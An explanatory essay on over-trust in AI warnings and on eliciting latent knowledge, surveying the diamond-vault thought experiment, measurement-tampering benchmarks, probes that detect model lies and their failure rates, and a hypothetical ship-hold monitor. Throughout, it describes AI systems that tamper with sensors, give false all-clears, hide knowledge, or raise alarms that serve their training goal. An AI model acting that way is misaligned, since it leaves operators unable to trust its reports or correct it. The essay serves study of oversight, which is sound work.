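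People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know nothing about it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

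This evidence applies more directly to the analyst than to the commanders, who may not have known that AI was involved. Their mistake may have been trusting a colleague's report as they ordinarily would. Labeling the cargo identification as a chatbot's would have given them a reason to ask for the documents, but the analyst already knew where it came from.

Evidence is mixed on whether making people responsible for checking works as a remedy. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that those who felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so an analyst's later account of having checked may not be reliable.

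The Pentagon is putting many more people in a position to make this mistake. Its January 2026 strategy, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification. Officials argue that the United States must not analyse intelligence more slowly than China. That is a serious argument, but wider use also means more errors. If only 1% of those staff asked one question a week that could lead to military action, and 1 answer in 1,000 was dangerously wrong, they would receive 30 dangerously wrong answers every week. Schuler reports that military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

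### The school gun alert

In October 2025, armed police responded to another false AI warning even though people had quickly checked and rejected it. A security system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, identified a possible gun in camera footage of a 16-year-old student, who had been holding an empty bag of Doritos. The system, made by Omnilert, uses AI to recognise weapons in images and is not a chatbot.

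This warning had a far better source than the claim about the ship. A camera had filmed the student, and the alert included the image, so a person could check the claim against it in seconds. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within minutes.

The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. About eight police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because its purpose was to send possible threats to people for rapid checking. That describes the software's job fairly, but the check didn't protect the student because the people who could send police were acting on the original alert.

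A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the warning, and anyone about to act should have to confirm that the warning still stands. The same applies to intelligence reports, but they are harder to cancel because copies can remain in databases for years. If an uncorrected copy of the false report about the Chinese ship is still in a database, another analyst's chatbot could retrieve it and cite it as a source.

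## When sensors can be fooled and the system knows more than it says

The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo was probably an ordinary chatbot error, and the false earthquake alert in Nevada came from faults in sensors and data links. Neither system could alter the evidence that people used to check it. Some AI systems can, and their training may also have rewarded them for answers that people find convincing. The sensors may then show that all is well, and the AI may report the same, even though its computations contain the information that something is wrong.

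Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the task of getting at information that a system has but doesn't report. The problem arises with AI models that learn from data, because developers can't simply read off what the models have learned. Most of the evidence comes from thought experiments and laboratory tests, not from hazard monitors in use.

### A diamond that people see only on camera

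Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor uses the camera images so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted images look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to images they would judge good.

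Many possible plans are too complicated for people to understand. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond but leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal produces images as good as those from a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

To predict those images correctly, the predictor has to take account of the fake. This is roughly what the researchers mean when they write that it "knows" the diamond has gone. They don't define knowledge formally, but one of their informal criteria is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and helps make its predictions accurate. An AI can know more than people in this sense even if both have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose operator receives all its laser-scanner data but can't interpret them.

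Developers can question the system by adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training might produce either a direct translator, which puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the images and gives that answer.

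| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a fake | Diamond | Gone | Safe |

### Why both reporters get the same score

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its total error on cases that people have labelled:

total error = sum, over the labelled cases, of the error between the reporter's answer and the human label

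People can label a case reliably only if they can tell what happened. In those cases, what they conclude is true, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same total error. The reporters differ only in cases like the last row of the table, which nobody watching the camera can label correctly.

Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases because the images fooled them, a perfect direct translator appears to make 20 errors, while a perfect human simulator appears to make none.

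We therefore can't tell from the AI's track record which reporter it has. Both reporters are equally likely to score perfectly on cases people can check, so a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 1. The trial of the heart-trace alarm didn't have this problem, because everyone can eventually see whether a patient has died.

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the system's own model of the world, and truthful if it is correct. If the people or software scoring the answers make mistakes in a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally in training will imitate the scorer. Even when the scorer makes no mistakes in training, the system may still imitate it if the scorer would make mistakes elsewhere and the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well.

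The theorem depends heavily on that last condition. Real training methods tend to favour some solutions over others with the same score, although nobody can yet reliably predict which. The theorem also covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings.

### Proposed solutions and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method produces the wrong reporter. That world doesn't have to be likely, because the researchers wanted a method that would work regardless of how the AI thinks.

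The first group of proposals is meant to produce better labels. A person could operate the vault, deliberately fool the other people watching, and then label the case correctly. This rules out a reporter that imitates the watchers, but not one that imitates a more careful watcher who would think of every trick a human operator could. Such a reporter would still fail when the AI used some fact about the world that no human knew.

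AI assistants could teach people those facts. But a large model may learn useful patterns in training much faster than people can understand them, even with help, so people's understanding could still lag behind the model's on any affordable budget.

People could instead adopt the AI's own model of the world, but that model may contain nothing that plainly corresponds to a diamond. An AI might represent the room only as an arrangement of atoms, and someone would have to work out which arrangements count as "the diamond is on the pedestal". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls this mapping between an AI's model and a human's the core difficulty.

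The second group of proposals keeps the same labels but penalises features that a human simulator seems likely to have.

| Feature penalised | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translator needs a dictionary, but a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary is longer than the model |
| Computing time | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning may be quick to imitate on the cases people can label |
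| Use of the predictor's later results | A simulator has to wait for the final images | What people will believe may be certain before the truth is |
| Compatibility with many predictors | A simulator needs only the images, so it works with any predictor | A simulator can include a test that makes it work with only one |
| Inconsistency between cases | A simulator treats each case separately | A reporter may learn a false story that is consistent |

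In the third and least obvious counterexample, a thief first makes the camera show a permanent picture of the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera shows the picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter rewarded during training for answering early may therefore answer "safe".

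The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One prize-winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In a series of imagined thefts, the thief puts up a false screen in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer each time, but the human simulator abruptly switches from "gone" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the record but greatly changes what it describes.

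Another popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. The center objected that false answers can still carry useful information if the second AI learns to read them as a code. It also received proposals to add sensors or make them harder to tamper with, but was mainly interested in cases where tampering can't be prevented.

These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training will fail. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case, and the researchers thought that penalties on computing time and inconsistency might still work. But the counterexamples matter to an operator because, under every proposal, some possible system would pass the same tests and give false all-clears.

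### The measurement tampering benchmark

Two years later, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested a narrower version of the problem experimentally. Measurement tampering means making several measurements show success without achieving it. The paper introduced four datasets, each with a "trusted" part, where the measurements always matched the truth, and an "untrusted" part, where they sometimes all falsely showed success. Detection methods could use the measurements in the untrusted part but not the true answers.

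| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs) | Three properties of the vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Did the company make the money? | The best method was far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Three properties of the new text | Did the original meet a condition? | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
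| Computer programs | Test results | Is the program correct? | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. If *h* is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates a score:

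score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

The method that did best on the stories used a probe to detect evidence of tampering. Researchers can't label the cases where tampering succeeded completely, but they can label the cases where the measurements disagree. They trained the probe to recognise those, hoping that the model represented partial and complete tampering in similar ways. Another method trained a probe to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that false successes would look stranger than real ones. A third removed information from the activations about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what remained in the trusted cases.

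The paper is inconsistent about how close these methods came to the ceiling on the vault data. One passage says the four best methods almost matched a probe trained on the true answers, but another says none came close. Either way, the results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small by today's standards, the examples were artificial, and the researchers didn't train any system to avoid detection.

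Their analysis of evidence has held up better. If the diamond is stolen and no one tampers with the two cameras, both will usually show an empty pedestal, whereas a bungled attempt to tamper with them may leave one still showing the diamond. Disagreement between the cameras is therefore evidence of tampering, but only if they rarely disagree otherwise. In the computer-program data, an ordinary bug could make some tests pass and others fail, so mixed results were weak evidence of tampering. Disagreement also can't identify who was responsible. If an intruder attacks the cameras and the AI successfully protects them, much of the evidence is the same as in a successful deception.

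### Reading internal states

In 2022, before the benchmark existed, Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels. They searched for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe measures truth. But other properties pass this test too. Given a statement and its negation, a typical person would usually believe one or the other, so the method could find the human simulator's answer just as easily.

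Later researchers mostly trained probes on known lies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had lied, and they trained a probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". Because both the honest models and some of the lying ones say "no", the probe can't succeed by using that answer alone.

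Some recent probes have scored well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 examples and compared them with AI monitors that read only a model's text. On one of the largest models, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misconduct began than the monitor did. The best probes also achieved an area under the curve of 0.98 in identifying politically motivated falsehoods, such as answers in which Chinese models repeated the government's position, compared with 0.89 for a simpler linear probe.

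A detector with a high area under the curve can still miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified work by AI agents. The probe's area under the curve was 0.979, but at a false alarm rate of 2% it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a rate of 1%, it caught 18.9%.

Even those rates make the probe look better than it is, because the false alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. Suppose a run counts as suspicious if the probe flags any turn in it, and errors on different turns are independent. An honest run of 20 turns would then set off a false alarm 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). The likelihood ratio of a flagged run would be about 1.7, not the 28 you get by dividing 56.8% by 2%.

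In the same experiment, the agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. This approach is useful because an operator often has no access to a commercial model's internals. However, the second model analyzes only the transcript, so it can't reveal anything that only Gemini's activations contained.

### Did the probe find a lie or an instruction to lie?

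Researchers usually get examples of lying by instructing a model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated these from lies that a model told without instruction. The detector's area under the curve was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The researchers tested probes on activations from responses that stated no facts and so could not be lies. The probes still detected whether the instructions had called for lying. A probe can evidently score well by detecting the instruction, which would not help with a hazard monitor that nobody has told to lie.

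The political falsehoods in *Telling FIBS* are an important exception, because they came mostly from how developers had trained the models rather than from an instruction in the prompt. Larger models and more training data may explain the better result. Another possible explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise official positions, which would not carry over to reports about a fire.

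Role-play also complicates lie detection, because a model playing a medieval doctor will make false statements without misleading anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on characters with false beliefs and reports failures and reliance on misleading correlations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it. This is a serious weakness for hazard warnings, since a false all-clear usually sounds more likely than a true warning.

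*MechELK* (2026) tries to address such correlations by changing activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. It reports finding the correct knowledge inside a model in 78.3% of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. That is a detection rate, so an operator would also need to know how often the method finds "knowledge" that isn't there.

### Training a model to report honestly

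Developers can also try to make the system report more honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit in a follow-up answer that an earlier answer was false, in the hope that they would also admit to hidden objectives.

One of its experiments examined what such training rewards. The researchers picked very hard exam questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When they trained the model on admissions that matched the correct answer rather than its own, most of the improvement in honesty elsewhere disappeared. Much of it returned when the admissions matched the model's own wrong answer. Trainers who correct an AI's sincere mistakes as if they were lies may therefore undo some of the honesty they are trying to teach.

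*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from poor to good, and then asking it in use for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022 but objected that a model can learn how answers vary across the evaluators in its training and still behave badly when asked about a far better one. The approach seems more promising for modest improvements in oversight.

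Other researchers try to elicit knowledge that a model doesn't disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Many of the techniques they tested helped an AI auditor guess the secret, and the most effective ones didn't need access to the model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality within the model to report on what the first one knows. It is less certain whether either approach works on knowledge that a model acquired in ordinary training, rather than knowledge that researchers planted.

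Once developers use a detector in training, it no longer provides independent evidence about the model. If they reward a model for passing a probe, a later pass may mean that the model is honest or only that it has learned to pass the probe. It makes sense to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checking.

### Is there a belief to elicit?

A sceptic can object that all this assumes a language model has stored beliefs, which it may not. A person who hides a fire believes that there is a fire. A model may give one probability when asked directly, another when offered a bet and a third when playing a character, and none of these need be a stored belief that the others distort. In that case, a probe would measure whatever its training examples happened to have in common.

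The objection has lost some force as models have improved. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, found that larger models pass checks for consistent beliefs more often. The most direct reply is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which asked nine models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet.

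They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

Here α sets how readily the model answers "yes" to that question, and β sets how strongly the answer depends on the belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others with an area under the curve above 0.90. A single stated probability captured over 90% of that predictive performance in the best models. Weaker models were much less coherent.

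When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. It is therefore risky to ask a fresh copy of a hazard monitor for its estimate and treat that as the estimate behind the alarm, because the copy that raised the alarm may have reached a different one.

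Coherence also doesn't distinguish the two reporters, because a human simulator could answer all 16 questions consistently if *z* were its estimate of what a person would conclude. None of the tasks gave the models a reason to hide anything, either.

Christiano and colleagues have a better answer to the sceptic, which is that the problem requires only that the information be somewhere in the computation and affect the predictions, even if it isn't stored as a single belief. If an AI correctly predicts that a camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has left with it, information about the theft must have affected the computation, whether or not we call that information a belief.

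### Three reports from a ship's hold

Suppose an AI system runs the ventilation in a ship's sealed hold, and its developers trained it to keep the temperature readings low. It might learn to direct cold air at the thermometers instead of the overheating cargo. The crew can't safely open the hatch to check, because fresh air could feed a fire.

In the first case, a false all-clear, the cargo is burning but the thermometers read normal and the AI reports no fire. Suppose the chance of a hidden fire, given normal readings, is 0.1%, and a direct translator would miss 5% of such fires. A human simulator would miss all of them, because it reports what the thermometers indicate. If the crew thinks the AI is equally likely to be either, its all-clear lowers the chance of fire only to about 0.053%. Repeating the question can never lower it below about 0.05%, since a human simulator will give the same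 answer every time. If the crew knew the AI was a direct translator, one all-clear would lower the chance to 0.005%.

In the second case, the AI correctly reports a fire while the thermometers read normal. A human simulator would never do this, so the alarm is also evidence that the AI is not one. If a direct translator gives false alarms in 1% of safe holds, the chance of fire rises to about 9%. A crew that dismissed the alarm because three thermometers read normal would be ignoring the AI when it is most useful.

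In the third case, the alarm is false and serves the system's training goal. Developers may have penalised missed fires so heavily that the AI learned to report danger whenever it could. Or they may have rewarded it for avoiding hazards, and nobody goes back to check whether a hazard that a ship or a Mars rover avoided was real. The crew can't tell such an alarm from one in the second case. Suppose there is a 40% chance that training produced a human simulator and a 10% chance that it produced this third kind of AI. Suppose also that the third kind catches as many fires as the translator but raises a false alarm in 10% of safe holds. The chance of fire after an alarm then drops from 9% to about 4%.

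A probe could help with the third case. If it flagged 57% of dishonest alarms and 2% of honest ones, a flag would lower the chance of fire from about 4% to 0.2%, while the absence of a flag would raise it only to about 6%. But the probe can't detect an honest mistake, and these rates are optimistic for a lie that nobody instructed the AI to tell.

It also helps to ask the system separately how probable a fire is and whether to act. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an AI is dishonest if it reports "fire" when it assigns a fire only a 5% probability, even if 5% is well above the threshold for acting. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models come close to following a threshold set in their instructions. If such a model gives a 1% probability and recommends flooding the hold, the mismatch is a reason to look at how its developers scored it.

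| Evidence | Does it separate a hidden fire from a safe hold? |
|---|---|
| More readings from thermometers that the AI can cool | No, because they would be normal either way |
| The AI's perfect record on fires that the thermometers detected | No, because both reporters would have it |
| A fluent explanation of the all-clear | Hardly, because a human simulator would also produce one |
| Thermometers that disagree with one another | Partly, but one may simply be broken |
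| A probe of the AI's internal state | Partly, if it works on lies that nobody instructed |
| The temperature of the deck above the hold, taken by hand | Yes, once a fire is hot enough to warm the steel |

The last check is easy to do and reversible, so even a 4% chance of fire easily justifies it. It is also worth doing occasionally after an all-clear, although if there is a hidden fire after 1 in 1,000 all-clears, the crew would make about a thousand checks for each fire they found.

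A staged test would be quicker. In port, engineers could put a safe heat source where the thermometers can't detect it but other data the AI receives, such as the fans' power draw, would reveal it. An AI that reported the heat would not be imitating someone who reads only the thermometers, though, as the vault counterexamples show, it might still be imitating a better-informed engineer. That may be good enough on a ship, because most hidden fires are probably of a kind an engineer would have thought to stage.
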